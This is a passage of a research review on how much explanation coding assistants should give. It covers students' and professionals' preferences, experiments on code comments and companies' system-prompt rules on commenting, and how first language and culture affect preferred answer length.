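Individual explanations are more informative about length. The function `LargestValue` finds the largest number in a list. GPT-3's lowest-rated explanation of it said in 12 words that the code returns the largest value. Students rated this almost as easy to understand as GPT-3's best-rated explanation (4.1, compared with 4.2), but less accurate (3.7, compared with 4.5). The explanation was correct but told students little that they couldn't get from the function's name, so they seem to have marked it down for leaving things out.

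The explanation students rated highest used about 70 words to describe how the code compares each number with the largest one so far. Students rated its length halfway between "ideal" and "a little too long." A student's complaint about length is therefore weak evidence that the student would have preferred a shorter answer.

Leinonen and colleagues also asked students what makes an explanation useful and examined 100 of the replies. Forty mentioned length, but students disagreed on the ideal length. Many wanted as much information as possible in as few words as possible, and 21 wanted the code explained line by line. Earlier researchers on teaching had usually rated line-by-line explanations below a short statement of what the code is for, so teachers and students may disagree about what makes a good explanation. Leinonen and colleagues suggest that students may come to value shorter, more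 abstract explanations as they gain experience, but this is a guess because everyone in the study was in a first-year course.

### What professionals want

Professionals have work to finish, but many are also learning. In *From Prompting to Verification*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026) surveyed 162 people who practice *vibe coding*, which means describing a program to an AI tool in ordinary language and judging the result mainly by running it. A third had no programming training, a third were novices and a third were professional developers.

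As expected, more professionals than novices used vibe coding for work (about 69% compared with 32%), and more novices than professionals used it for assignments or learning (half compared with 26%). Yet the median answer in both groups was "agree" to a question about whether they used vibe coding to learn or explore new languages or frameworks. An assistant that gave every professional only finished code would therefore fail those using it to learn.

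People without training tended to agree that they sometimes gave up on debugging because they couldn't understand the AI's code. Novices were neutral on average, and professionals tended to disagree. But when Fawzy and colleagues asked what would make AI-written code easier and safer to use or trust, the three groups wanted broadly similar things, including explanations of what the code does and why. One participant wanted tools that "give reasons for the code as we go." The survey did not cover how long the explanations should be.

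These group labels are somewhat unreliable. Of 96 people who described their experience twice, about four weeks apart, 25 put themselves in a different group the second time. The labels also did little to improve predictions about checking and debugging that already accounted for how long people had been vibe coding, how much they did each week and how much they coded without it. Recent practice may therefore be a better guide than the word "professional" to what someone can do with an answer.

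Some users do want as little explanation as possible. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-JOURNEY*, built a test in which coding assistants work with simulated users. To make these users realistic, they had language models label and sort records of real people working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. They ended up with three preferences about detail:

- *Brief* users want conclusions, commands, changes or next steps directly, without a long background. They resemble the participants in Mozannar and colleagues' study who wanted only code unless they asked for more.
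- *Structured* users want causes, fixes, risks and next steps set out separately.
- *Detailed* users want background, mechanisms, limits and evidence that the change works.

The next table shows how common each preference was in three groups relative to all users. A value of 1 means the preference was as common in that group as among all users.

| Group | Records | Brief | Structured | Detailed |
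|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Product managers | 530 | 1.08 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| New developers | 1,146 | 1.09 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Software architects | 589 | 0.77 | 1.62 | 1.53 |

A "new developer" here is a competent programmer who is new to the project, and an "architect" is an expert who knows its structure and history. A fourth group, people who can't program, had only 27 records. Architects were the least likely of the other three groups to want brief answers and the most likely to want structured or detailed ones.

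Such ratios can make a modest difference look large. If each record has exactly one of the three preferences, the published figures imply that about 72% of all records showed a preference for brief answers, 23% for structured answers and 5% for detailed ones. By this estimate, about 79% of new developers' records and 56% of architects' showed a preference for brief answers, meaning direct conclusions and commands. Most of the architects' other records showed a preference for structured answers, which are organized but not necessarily longer, and fewer than one in ten of all architects' records showed a preference for detailed ones.

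The architects' work may explain part of the difference. They were more likely than average to discuss the plan before the assistant started and to check its results systematically, and a person who has to approve a change needs to know its risks. A new developer working in small steps may need only the next command. The labels also come from a model's reading of the conversation, so people who write briefly may be mislabeled as wanting brief answers.

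Deng and colleagues gave each simulated user traits that were unusually common in its group, even if most real members lacked them. The simulated architect always wants structured answers, for example, although more than half of the real architects' records were probably brief. The researchers chose the profiles to cover a variety of users, and say the profiles don't reproduce how common each behavior is. A company that tuned its assistant on these simulated users could exaggerate the differences between real users.

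These studies show that students and professionals often have different goals. But none of them gave the same answers to students and professionals of equal skill, so they don't show that being a student or a professional changes how much explanation a person wants.

### How large the difference is

Preferences seem to vary little between skill levels compared with how much they vary among people of similar skill. In the Claude Code records, a brief answer is the best single guess whether the person is a new developer, a product manager or an architect. In Fang and colleagues' study, beginners and experts differed by 1.5 percentage points. First-year students taking the same course disagreed about how long an explanation should be.

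It is also unclear whether experience makes people want shorter or longer answers. Higher-skill programmers found the scaffolded error message wordy, but architects were more likely than other developers to want a full answer, and Copilot users were less satisfied when answers were below their level. These findings are compatible if experienced people want less about what they already know and more about what they don't. An architect asking about the function that remembers names could skip the explanation of when Python creates the list, but might want to know which other parts of the project rely on the current behavior. The resulting answer could be as long as a beginner's.

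Beginners' preferences may likewise depend more on content than on length. The students disliked a 12-word explanation that repeated a function's name, while lower-skill programmers responded well to error messages of about 25 words that gave a cause and a place to look. The tasks also differed, since the students were studying working code and the programmers were trying to fix errors.

Length may still have an effect that these studies could not detect. To test for it, researchers would have to change only the number of words, keeping the facts and their order the same, then measure participants' skill and have them both choose an answer and use it.

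## How many comments code should carry, and for whom

A chatbot's explanation stays in the chat, but its code comments go into the file with the code. The person who asked the question reads the comments first, and colleagues who never saw the question may read them years later.

Comments also need upkeep. Python ignores them, so if someone changes the code but forgets the comment beside it, no error message shows that the comment is now wrong. *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow* (Figl, Kirchner and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Jabrayilzade and colleagues of 899 comments in three Java projects. The most common faults were misdescribing the code and stating the obvious.

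### Four kinds of comment

This function counts customers by their email addresses:

```python
def count_customers(emails):
    """Return the number of different customers in a list of emails."""
    unique = set()                  # A set keeps only one copy of each value.
    for email in emails:            # Go through the emails one by one.
        unique.add(email.lower())   # Billing treats Ana@x.org and ana@x.org as one customer.
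    return len(unique)
```

- "Go through the emails one by one" *restates the line*.
- "A set keeps only one copy of each value" *teaches a concept*.
- The comment about billing *gives a reason*.
- The text in triple quotes *documents the interface*, meaning what the function takes and returns. Python programmers call this a docstring. Many code editors display it to people who use the function without opening it.

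How useful a comment is depends on what the reader already knows. An expert could do without the comment about sets but would need the one about the billing rule, because the rule can't be worked out from the code. A beginner may need both, and someone who can't yet read a `for` loop may even learn from the comment that restates it.

The comments also differ in how much upkeep they need. The one about sets will stay true, but the one about billing becomes false if the company changes its rule. A count of comments doesn't show any of these differences.

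### Experts comparing lightly and heavily commented code

Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, asked experienced programmers which of two Python solutions they would choose in their daily work. The two solutions solved the same problem but differed in one of four qualities:

- *Commenting* is the share of lines that are comments or docstrings.
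- *Modularity* is how far the code is split into separate functions and modules.
- *Complexity* is how quickly running time and memory use grow with the size of the input.
- *Readability* is a score calculated from features such as line length and the number of loops.

To make the commenting pairs, the researchers had CodeGemma-7B, a small language model from Google, write heavily commented versions of existing solutions that had few comments. They checked the new versions by hand. On average, the share of comment lines was 26 percentage points higher in the new versions. The researchers made the modularity pairs similarly but used human-written solutions for the other two qualities. About 14% of the model-written versions produced different output from the originals. The researchers traced this to random test data and small formatting differences, not faulty logic.

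The 73 experts had computer science degrees and a background in software engineering. To qualify, each had to tell the two versions apart in eight pairs without a mistake. Three experts then rated each pair from 0 (strongly prefer the first solution) to 5 (strongly prefer the second), with no neutral option. They could see which solution had "minimal" and which "extensive" commenting.

| Quality | Pairs | Average difference between two experts' ratings |
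|---|---:|---:|
| Commenting | 765 | 1.93 points |
| Modularity | 706 | 1.81 |
| Complexity | 1,030 | 1.67 |
| Readability | 442 | 1.49 |

Experts disagreed most about comments. Two experts' ratings differed by about 1.94 points on average, the difference expected if they had picked among the six ratings at random. They may still have answered carefully, because ratings can differ just as much when some experts always want more comments and others always want fewer. Mokhova and colleagues chose not to calculate a standard agreement statistic because they did not expect a matter of taste to have a correct answer.

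The experts also had to choose without knowing who would maintain the code. In a preliminary survey of 25 software engineers, respondents said the right amount of commenting depends on the project and the company. Two experts who imagined different workplaces could therefore give opposite ratings even if they agreed about what each workplace needed.

Another difficulty is that some of the comments the experts saw only repeated the code. In one pair, which contains a function that calculates Fibonacci numbers, the heavily commented version adds "Base case: if n is 1, return 0." above the lines that check whether `n` is 1 and return 0. One expert strongly preferred this version, while two others clearly preferred the one with fewer comments. Those two may have been rejecting redundant comments rather than comments in general. The instructions to CodeGemma-7B asked for code that would score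 high on commenting, and a comment that repeats the code raises the score as much as one that gives a reason.

Mokhova and colleagues do not summarize the experts' reasons for preferring more or fewer comments. They collected written reasons from 26 experts for 514 pairs, but asked for them only where an expert had a slight preference, so experts with strong views didn't have to explain them.

The published examples are all about complexity, but comments come up in them too. Two experts discussed the same program, which finds the longest sequence of characters that two strings share. One praised its precise comments and said they made the more complex code acceptable. The other thought it needed comments explaining the steps.

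Since all 73 participants were experts, their disagreement does not tell us what beginners want, or whether beginners disagree as much.

### How models judged the same pairs

Mokhova and colleagues first tested whether language models choose code that fits their stated preferences. They asked 13 models to choose between two descriptions, such as "minimal commenting" and "extensive commenting," and then between two pieces of code that fit those descriptions. Across all four qualities tested, the two choices matched only 25% of the time for GPT-5 mini, 27% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 35% for Gemini 3 Flash. Guessing would give 50%, so these three models tended to pick the code that contradicted their stated preference.

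Some other models seemed more consistent only because they favored whichever option came first or second. Qwen3-8B's choices matched 90% of the time, but it never chose the same solution after the researchers swapped the order of the options. Even GPT-5 mini chose the same solution in both orders only 63% of the time.

Five models then rated the pairs on the experts' scale. The table shows the results for commenting. The first column of figures gives the average distance between a model's rating and the mean of the three experts' ratings. The second compares how often the model and the experts used each point on the scale, where 0 means the frequencies were identical.

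| Model | Distance from the experts' mean | Difference in use of the scale |
|---|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-GRM-16B | 1.64 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.71 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 1.85 | 0.51 |
| Llama-3-70B | 2.29 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.31 | 0.26 |

GPT-5 mini gave roughly as many high and low ratings as the experts did, the closest match of any model, but its ratings of individual pairs were the furthest from theirs. The other models mostly used the ends of the scale.

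Four of the five models were further from the experts on commenting than on any other quality. Part of that distance comes from disagreement among the experts. When three people disagree, their mean rating tends to fall near the middle, so a model that always gives extreme ratings will be far from it. Neither measure shows whether a model's ratings favored more or fewer comments than the experts' ratings did. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more consistent.

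The researchers examined 20 pairs that differed in complexity to see why GPT-5 mini disagreed with the experts. The model's judgments sometimes relied on assumptions that weren't in the problem, or on other qualities of the code, including its comments. If comments sway judgments about speed and memory, they may also affect comparisons where nobody asks about comments.

### What comments do for beginners and experienced readers

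Figl and colleagues compared novices with more experienced programmers. They showed 91 people three Python questions laid out as on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Each question had three answers, all with a short explanation before the code. One answer had *block comments* (on their own lines), one had *inline comments* (at the ends of lines of code), and one had no comments. Participants rated each answer's helpfulness on a seven-point scale.

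| Group | Block comments | Inline comments | No comments |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Novices (up to one year of programming, 30 people) | 5.60 | 4.70 | 4.07 |
| Experts (two years or more, 61 people) | 5.48 | 5.10 | 4.39 |

Both groups found commented code more helpful. Experienced programmers, like novices, rated block comments highest, although the researchers had expected them to want short comments or none. The gap in ratings between block and inline comments was larger among novices (p = 0.042). The gap between block comments and no comments also seemed larger among novices, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). Two years of programming is a low threshold for expertise, so the results may not apply to people like those Mokhova and colleagues recruited.

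The two versions differed in how much the comments explained, as well as where they were placed. In the published excerpts, from a number-guessing game, the block comments explain nearly every step, including what Python's `input` function does, while the inline version has only two comments. Novices may have valued the extra explanation rather than having comments on separate lines.

Participants also rated how much each part of an answer mattered to them. The explanation outside the code got the highest average, 69.6 out of 100. Beginners may therefore get much of the teaching they want from that explanation rather than from comments in the code.

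*Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (Li, Treude and Turel, 2025) reports an experiment in which 173 participants first tried to solve a JavaScript problem alone. They then received a correct GPT-4 solution, with or without comments, and could use as much of it as they liked. The researchers measured how closely each person's final code resembled GPT-4's, ignoring comments.

The researchers had expected comments to increase copying, especially among less expert programmers. Comments affected how much code people adopted, but the effect did not depend on expertise. The measure of expertise combined experience, skill in JavaScript and familiarity with the topic, so it was more thorough than years of programming alone. Copying code does not show that someone understands it. Comments might help people follow a solution, or just make it look trustworthy.

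Li and colleagues review older experiments that measured understanding more directly. Takang and colleagues found that comments improved comprehension whatever naming style the code used. Nurvitadhi and colleagues found that comments on individual methods (functions that belong to a class) helped people understand Java code, while comments describing a whole class made no significant difference. But Börstler and Paech found that comments of any quality made code seem more readable, so a labeler who goes by first impressions could reward useless comments.

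A few well-chosen words can help readers understand code. In *Providing Information About Implemented Algorithms Improves Program Comprehension* (2025), participants completed four exercises in understanding and changing a program, and labels naming the algorithms in one group's code improved comprehension. Such a label probably helps most when the reader already knows how the algorithm works, since a beginner who has never heard of it mainly gets a name to look up.

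Beginners and experts also write different comments. *Using Students as Experimental Subjects in Software Engineering Research* (2015) describes a task in which programmers documented a program. Its header files listed the functions available to other code, and experts put three times as many comments there as in the main code files, while novices did the opposite. Within the code files, experts wrote more comments about whole functions than about lines, and novices wrote twice as many about lines. The review suggests that experts have learned from reading other people's code that general explanations matter more than details.

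Reading habits may differ too. In a 1990 eye-tracking study that Figl and colleagues cite, both groups spent a lot of time looking at comments, but novices spent significantly more. That could mean that novices relied on the comments more or found them harder to understand.

These findings seem to favor generous commenting, but they mostly come from people reading unfamiliar code for the first time. In the experiments by Figl and Li, participants didn't have to keep the comments accurate or reread them six months later.

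### The rules companies give their coding assistants

Coding assistants that edit files follow a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request. The published system prompts from three large companies have all favored few code comments.

In June 2025, Willison's *Gemini CLI* quoted the rules on code comments from Google's Gemini CLI, an open-source assistant that runs in a text terminal. The model was instructed to comment sparingly, to explain why the code does something rather than what it does, and never to talk to the user through comments. It could add more comments if the user asked.

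*Using GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI's guide to one of its earlier coding models, recommends a prompt with a similar rule. The model should add a brief comment only where the code is not self-explanatory, such as before a complex block, and "usage of these comments should be rare." It should also act as an "autonomous senior engineer" and write a concise final message explaining what changed, where and why, which moves most of the explanation out of the file.

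Anthropic once told Claude Code to "default to writing no comments" and to use at most one short line when it did comment. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) explains that older models often wrote incorrect comments. The company accepted that the rule would sometimes be wrong, for example for very complex code or for users with their own preferences. For newer models, it replaced the rule with an instruction to write code that reads like the surrounding code and to "match its comment density, naming, and idiom."

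Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* still offers a stricter option for developers whose assistant adds more than they asked for. They can tell it to comment only where the logic isn't self-evident, and not to add comments to code it didn't change.

These defaults mainly serve experienced developers working on an existing project. They keep redundant comments out of shared files, which leaves fewer to update. But whether code is "self-explanatory" depends on the reader. A beginner may not know why `count_customers` uses `set()`, though an experienced Python programmer needs no comment to explain it. Matching the surrounding code suits a team with an established style but gives little guidance to a beginner starting with an empty file.

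An assistant can serve both readers by explaining sets in the chat and keeping the billing rule in the file. The beginner needs the explanation only until they understand sets, but anyone who later wants to remove `.lower()` needs to know the billing rule and probably won't have the chat.

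## First language and cultural conventions of explanation

Most programming languages use English keywords, and most of the documentation and error messages that programmers read are in English. Becker (2019), in *Parlez-vous Java?*, cites an estimate that 95% of the world's population has a first language other than English, and infers that native English speakers are probably a minority among programmers.

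A person's first language could affect which technical answer suits them in four ways:

- Reading usually takes longer in a second language, so every unneeded sentence costs more.
- Programming is full of English words and abbreviations, and a reader who doesn't know them needs more explanation.
- Schools and workplaces may teach different habits about how much a writer should spell out and how much a reader should work out.
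- Language models may write longer, shorter or worse answers in some languages than in others.

Differences in how models write tell us about the software, not its users, but it is easy to mistake them for differences in taste.

### Slow reading and unfamiliar words

Slow reading is a reason to keep an answer short, while missing vocabulary is a reason to explain more, and the same person may have both problems. Here are two explanations of the function that remembers names:

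> A mutable default persists across calls, since evaluation happens at definition time.

> Python creates the list once, when it runs the `def` line. Every call without a list uses that same list.

The compact version has 12 words and the plain version has 20. A second-language reader who doesn't know "mutable" or "persists" will probably understand the plain version sooner. But an experienced programmer with weak English may know "mutable" from work, and the compact version would save them time.

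Suppose a second-language reader takes half a second to read a word and 30 seconds to look up a term. A ten-word definition takes this reader five seconds to read, and saves 25 if the term is new to them. A fluent reader who takes a quarter of a second per word loses only 2.5 seconds to a definition they don't need. These figures are invented, but they show why misjudging the length of an answer can cause more trouble for a second-language reader, who takes longer to read an unneeded sentence and may find it harder to look up what the answer leaves out.

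Reading and learning seem to take more effort in a second language. In a survey of 908 environmental scientists, non-native English speakers put more effort into scientific work in English than native speakers did, especially early in their careers. *Structural Silence* (2026), a paper on how AI serves speakers of underrepresented languages, cites an experiment by Roussel and colleagues with 294 students in higher education. The students learned less from material in a foreign language than from material in their own when the rest of the teaching was the same.

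Programmers who read in a second language may have more trouble with the prose than with the code. In *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (2025), beginners had to understand both prompts (instructions to a language model) and code that a model had written. Those who grew up without English succeeded on 68% of the prompts, compared with 82% for those who grew up with English and another language and 88% for those who grew up with only English. The researchers could not conclude that the groups differed in understanding the code, though the sample may have been too small to reveal a difference. Still, the result suggests that a good code example could help some second-language readers more than another paragraph would.

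English keywords look like an obvious obstacle. Becker shows English speakers what this is like by translating the traditional first Java program into Irish, so that `public static void` becomes `poiblí statach folús`. Abbreviations are harder still, because a learner has to know that `getch` in C stands for "get character" before a dictionary can help.

It isn't clear how much knowing English helps with programming keywords, even for native speakers. Becker describes experiments by Stefik and Siebert in which novices, most of them native English speakers, wrote code in six programming languages. The novices were no more accurate in Java or Perl than in a language with randomly generated keywords, although they did better in Python and Ruby.

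There is some evidence that translated keywords help beginners. Dasgupta and Hill studied Scratch, a programming website for young people, which lets users work in their own language. According to Becker, novices who used Scratch in languages such as German, Italian and Portuguese started using new programming concepts sooner than novices in the same countries who used it in English. *A Multilingual Python Programming Language* (2025) gives the number of users as over 15,000, across five countries. Dasgupta and Hill did not assign the languages at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

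Outside the classroom, programmers have been slow to adopt translated error messages, partly because it is harder to find help online with a translated term. An answer for a second-language reader may therefore need both the English term and its translation, which makes it longer. Programmers from non-English-speaking countries are also asked to write their comments in English under PEP 8, Python's style guide, so a team in Lisbon may have to read and write its shared explanations in a second language.

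### What learners asked for

*Non-Native English Speakers Learning Computer Programming* (Guo, 2018) analyzed 840 survey responses from speakers of 74 native languages in 86 countries. Guo recruited them through Python Tutor, a website that shows what a program does at each step. Salazar's class slides, *Bilingual Learning in English and Programming*, report that the survey ran from December 2016 to August 2017 through a link at the bottom of the site, and that 22% of respondents were native English speakers.

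The non-native speakers had trouble reading instructional materials, taking part in technical conversations, and reading and writing code. Some found it hard to learn English and programming at the same time. One French respondent said a single unfamiliar technical word could make a whole sentence unclear.

These respondents asked for simplified English without culturally specific slang, more visuals and multimedia, code examples that don't depend on knowing a particular culture, and dictionaries built into the text. None of these requests is for a particular length. Simplified English may take more words, as in the explanation of the default list, while a diagram can replace a paragraph. A built-in dictionary adds explanation only for readers who open it, much like the glossary that suited university students in the experiment by Yeung and colleagues. Overall, the respondents seem to have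 wanted text that is easy to read, with extra help available when they need it.

The survey probably missed the people who struggle most with English. Of the non-native speakers, 83% rated their English reading as proficient or fully fluent, and only 3% called themselves beginners. Someone who could not read the site is unlikely to have reached the link. Native speakers might also like plain wording and more pictures, so the list doesn't show that second-language readers want something different.

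Drawing on Guo's paper, Becker also says that students who struggle to phrase a question in English, or who worry about their mistakes, are less likely to ask for clarification. A short answer that invites further questions therefore helps them less than it helps a confident native speaker. A chatbot may make asking easier, though, because nobody is listening and the question doesn't have to be in English.

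### Asking in one's own language

Some students still prefer English when given the choice. Prather, Leinonen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Programming Language Barrier*, asked students in three countries to solve small programming problems by writing prompts in their first language. Students saw what a function should do, for example that `scramble("zoo", 2)` should return `bqq`, and described it in words. A language model turned the description into code, and students could revise the prompt if the code failed a set of tests.

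| First language | Students | Prompts in that language | Prompts that produced correct code |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Portuguese | 27 undergraduates in Portugal, using Python | 428 | 18% |
| Chinese | 19 students on a postgraduate course in New Zealand, using Python | 40 | 15% |
| Arabic | 34 undergraduates in Saudi Arabia, using Java | 1,123 | 5% |

(The prompts counted here may include English programming terms such as "string." The number of students is the number in each class.)

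The low success rates are for single prompts, and most students who attempted the first problem eventually solved it. The Portuguese speakers generally found the exercise easy, while many Arabic speakers said the model did not understand them well and that English would have worked better.

The students who preferred English gave different reasons. Some thought the model understood it better. Others had learned programming from English documentation and videos, and one Chinese speaker said writing in Chinese felt like translating their own thoughts. Another said English was slower but forced them to organize their ideas, whereas in Chinese they wrote smoothly and left things out. Students who preferred their first language mostly said they could express themselves better in it. One Arabic speaker found Arabic easier but added that it "requires a lot of explanation."

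The three groups differed in education and programming language as well as first language, so the table can't show how much first language mattered. The students were also choosing which language to ask in, and the model replied with code, so their comments don't show how much explanation they wanted to read.

*Leveraging LLM Tutoring Systems for Non-Native English Speakers in Introductory CS Courses* (Villegas Molina, Montalvo and colleagues, 2024) examines CodeHelp, a chatbot that gives explanations and guides students toward a solution without writing it for them. The researchers offered it for five weeks in a fast-paced introductory course at a North American university, for students who had already done some programming. They analyzed data from 109 native and 61 non-native speakers of English.

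CodeHelp at first replied only in English, but the researchers had it changed to reply in the language of the question. Even so, only 25 of the 269 questions from non-native speakers (9%) were in a language other than English. Most of the 25 were in Chinese, and 17 mixed in English, mainly Java keywords.

The survey suggests why. About two-thirds of the non-native speakers who answered said they did not know technical terms such as "inheritance" in their first language, and about half said they found computing ideas hard to understand in it. One explained that all the course materials had been in English. These students could find a fully translated answer harder to read than the English one. Keeping the technical terms in English might help, but while 42% said this would make them more likely to ask in their first language, 32% disagreed.

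One survey question comes close to measuring preferences about explanation depth. Students rated, from 1 to 5, whether CodeHelp gave them "just enough information" to continue without revealing the answer. Non-native speakers averaged 3.77 and native speakers 3.67, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After correction for multiple comparisons, the two groups did not differ significantly on any of the 22 statements they both rated. This is weak evidence that first language made little difference to how much help these students wanted. All of them had enough English to study at an English-speaking university, and the question was about how much of the solution to reveal rather than the length of the explanation.

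Non-native speakers who signed up also asked fewer questions, averaging 7.3 each compared with 9.8 for native speakers. If they ask fewer follow-ups, the first answer matters more to them. But the effect was small, and a few heavy users could have produced it.

#### Liking bilingual teaching and learning from it

Accounts of an experiment in India disagree about whether teaching in two languages improved learning. Soosai Raj and colleagues taught one group of Tamil-speaking students about linked lists, a way of storing data, in a mixture of Tamil and English, and another group in English only. *Structural Silence* reports that the bilingual group did better, but Salazar reports no significant difference on the final test between the 51 students in the bilingual group and the 52 in the English group. Prather and colleagues conclude from earlier research that teaching in students' first language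 does not seem to change what they learn, although they enjoy it.

Salazar reports that students liked the use of both languages and that some felt more comfortable in class. That is a good reason to offer both, but comfort is a separate outcome from learning, as it was in the experiments on explanations for beginners.

*Multi-sourced AI Tutor for Non-Native English Speaker Students* (Shen, Ai and colleagues, 2026) presents a tutor that accepts questions in Mandarin, answers in both Mandarin and English, and adds a glossary of difficult technical terms and error messages. The reply is roughly twice as long as it would be in one language. But the student can read one version and consult the other when a term is unclear, so the total length of a bilingual answer is a poor measure of the effort needed to read it.

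It remains unclear whether students want such answers, because no students used the tutor in Shen and colleagues' study. The researchers tested it on 91 posts that students in a data science course had written in English, which the researchers translated into Mandarin. They also judged the replies themselves, and rated 84% of them correct and helpful. The tutor produced glossaries for only 64%.

#### Better models, fewer reasons to switch to English

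Some of the students' reasons for preferring English, such as helping ChatGPT understand them, may be out of date. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) cites a 2024 test in which the success rate of Code Llama, an early coding model, fell by 37.8% when the prompts were in Chinese instead of English. *Large Language Models for Code Generation from Multilingual Prompts* (2026) found no significant drop in code quality with non-English prompts, and says teachers can use their own language without worrying about performance.

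However, working code doesn't guarantee an equally good explanation. *A Study on the Impact of Natural Language Differences in Prompts* (2026) reviews a comparison of five coding models in Chinese, Dutch, English, Greek and Polish, which found significant differences between languages in how informative and coherent the output was. Some models have also given worse answers to questions in English from people who seemed to be non-native speakers. If a student prefers a model's English answer because its Greek answer is vague, that preference could disappear with the next model.

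### Do cultures differ in how much they spell out?

Two theories from the last century predict that first language and culture affect how much explanation people want. In the first, the linguist John Hinds argued in 1987 that languages differ in who is responsible for making a text understood. In *writer-responsible* languages such as English, readers expect the writer to state the point and connect the steps. In *reader-responsible* languages, with Japanese as the main example, writers leave more of the connections to the reader.

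In *Beyond Culture* (1976), the anthropologist Edward Hall distinguished *high-context* communication, which relies on what people already share, from *low-context* communication, which puts most of the message into words. People who apply the theory usually describe Japan and China as high-context cultures and Germany and the United States as low-context ones.

Neither Hinds's theory nor Hall's implies that a Japanese programmer will want the two-line fix for the default list and a German one the numbered steps. Hinds was writing about essays and articles, whose readers may enjoy working out a connection, but someone with a broken program may not. Hall's theory could even predict the opposite, because high-context communication depends on a shared background, and a user shares very little with a chatbot. Someone used to relying on shared context may need more words without it.

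#### Studies of manuals

Technical manuals are a better test than essays, because people read them to get something done. In *Learning How to Use a Cellular Phone*, Honold (1999) studied how people in Germany and China learned to use their phones. Honold used "cultural standards," descriptions of what is normal in each country, to derive hypotheses about how people would look for information. The study combined usability tests and a questionnaire with four focus groups in each country, involving 26 people in China and 24 in Germany.

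Researchers asked the focus groups how they had learned to use the phone, which is a broader question than what they wanted from the manual. People can also learn from friends or by pressing buttons, so someone who reads little of a manual may want a shorter one or may have a better way to learn.

Later comparisons of Chinese and Western users found that headings and other structuring elements in manuals mattered less to Chinese users, and pictures mattered more. Guo's respondents, who came from 86 countries, also asked for visuals, so this preference is hardly specific to China. Neither finding shows how many words a manual should have.

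#### Problems with the cultural explanation

The samples in such research are often small. Fifty people in eight focus groups can suggest what to investigate, but people in a focus group influence one another. A sample of 26 phone users is too small to represent China.

Differences between nationalities can also come from experience, education and the quality of the manuals people are used to. If the participants in one country have owned phones for longer, they will need less explanation whatever their culture, as the expertise reversal effect predicts. Someone who has only seen badly translated manuals has good reason to ask a friend instead, and a researcher could mistake that for a cultural preference for learning from people.

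In a study of a programming class cited by Becker, Li and Prasad found that native English speakers liked examples and practice much more than non-native speakers did, while non-native speakers liked lectures more. They suspected that the cause was culture rather than language, but their comparison also could not separate the effects of the two.

National averages also easily turn into stereotypes. Hall did not publish measurements to support his ranking of cultures, and even a real average difference would be a poor guide to what one person wants. First-year students on the same course wanted different lengths of explanation, and experts in the same field disagreed about comments. With this much variation within groups, a label such as "Chinese" or "German" would have to be a strong predictor to be useful.

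Programmers may also have a culture of their own. Those in Seoul and São Paulo learn from much of the same documentation and many of the same forum answers. Prather and colleagues cite a comparison of English-language programming instruction on three continents that found the instruction remarkably uniform. A Korean programmer may have learned how much a technical text should explain from Python's tutorial rather than from Korean essays.

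### Raters in ten Indian languages

Developers increasingly collect judgments in languages other than English. Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024), in *PARIKSHA*, asked people in India to compare answers from 30 models in ten languages, including Hindi, Tamil and Bengali. Raters saw two answers on a smartphone, chose the better one or declared a tie, and explained their choice aloud. Three native speakers judged each of the 21,690 pairs. Many workers at the company that ran the ratings come from rural and marginalized communities, which AI developers rarely consult.

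The raters slightly favored longer answers. When one answer was 40 to 100 words longer than the other, GPT-4, which judged the same pairs, chose it about 60% of the time, and the human raters favored length a little more than GPT-4 did. The preference weakened when the difference was over 100 words. Watts and colleagues limited answers to 300 words and suspect that many of the longest ones contained gibberish, because some of the models wrote these languages badly.

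This doesn't show that speakers of Indian languages like long answers more than other people do. The study had no comparison group of English speakers, and Chen and colleagues found that longer answers got higher ratings in their data too. The longer answers may also have been better. Watts and colleagues noticed that raters liked good formatting, everyday language and explanations with examples, and examples make answers longer. If a weak model could write only one clumsy sentence, its answer would lose because it was poor rather than because it was short.

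The questions also had little to do with programming. Each language had 20 prompts: five about health, five about finance and ten about local culture. One asked how a debit card differs from a credit card. The researchers recorded nothing about the raters except their native language, so nobody can check whether education or knowledge of the subject affected their choices. All the raters read in their native language, so the study didn't measure the extra work of reading in a second one.

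### The same questions in six languages

Baluta (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models*, put 12 prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6, three times each, in six languages, without mentioning length. The French answers averaged 266 words, the Spanish and Italian about 239, the Romanian 220, the English 213 and the German 205. The French answers were 30% longer than the German ones by word count.

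But words are not the same size in every language. German joins nouns into compounds that other languages write as phrases, and this happens often in technical text:

| English | German | French |
|---|---|---|
| gradient descent (2 words) | Gradientenabstieg (1) | descente de gradient (3) |
| learning rate (2) | Lernrate (1) | taux d'apprentissage (2, counting by spaces) |

A French answer can therefore have more words than a German one and say the same thing. A researcher could measure how much of the 30% comes from this by having answers professionally translated between the two languages and counting the words again. If the French versions were 20% longer, grammar and spelling would account for most of Baluta's gap.

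The measured difference in length between languages also depends on the unit. The models in *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (2026) answered English questions either in English or in another language. Answers in the other language were 52% shorter in words and 54% shorter in characters, but only 25% shorter in tokens. This works out to about 1.4 tokens per word in English and 2.3 in the other language, so the software was splitting the non-English words into smaller pieces. The same token limit would therefore allow far fewer words in that language. Chinese and Japanese don't put spaces between words, so counting words in them requires deciding where each word ends.

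Some of the difference in answer length between languages is real, but it varies by model. In the same research, GPT-4o averaged 543 words in English and 157 in the other language, while Claude 3.5 Haiku averaged 171 and 126. *Cross-Lingual Gaps in Visual STEM Reasoning* (2026) tested models on science and math questions with images, in English and six Indian languages. Aya-Vision-8B averaged 310 to 514 characters in the Indian languages and 123 in English, whereas GPT-4o's answers in the Indian languages were no longer than its English ones. If models reflected a shared preference among speakers of Indian languages for long or short answers, their answers in those languages should all be longer than their English ones or all be shorter.

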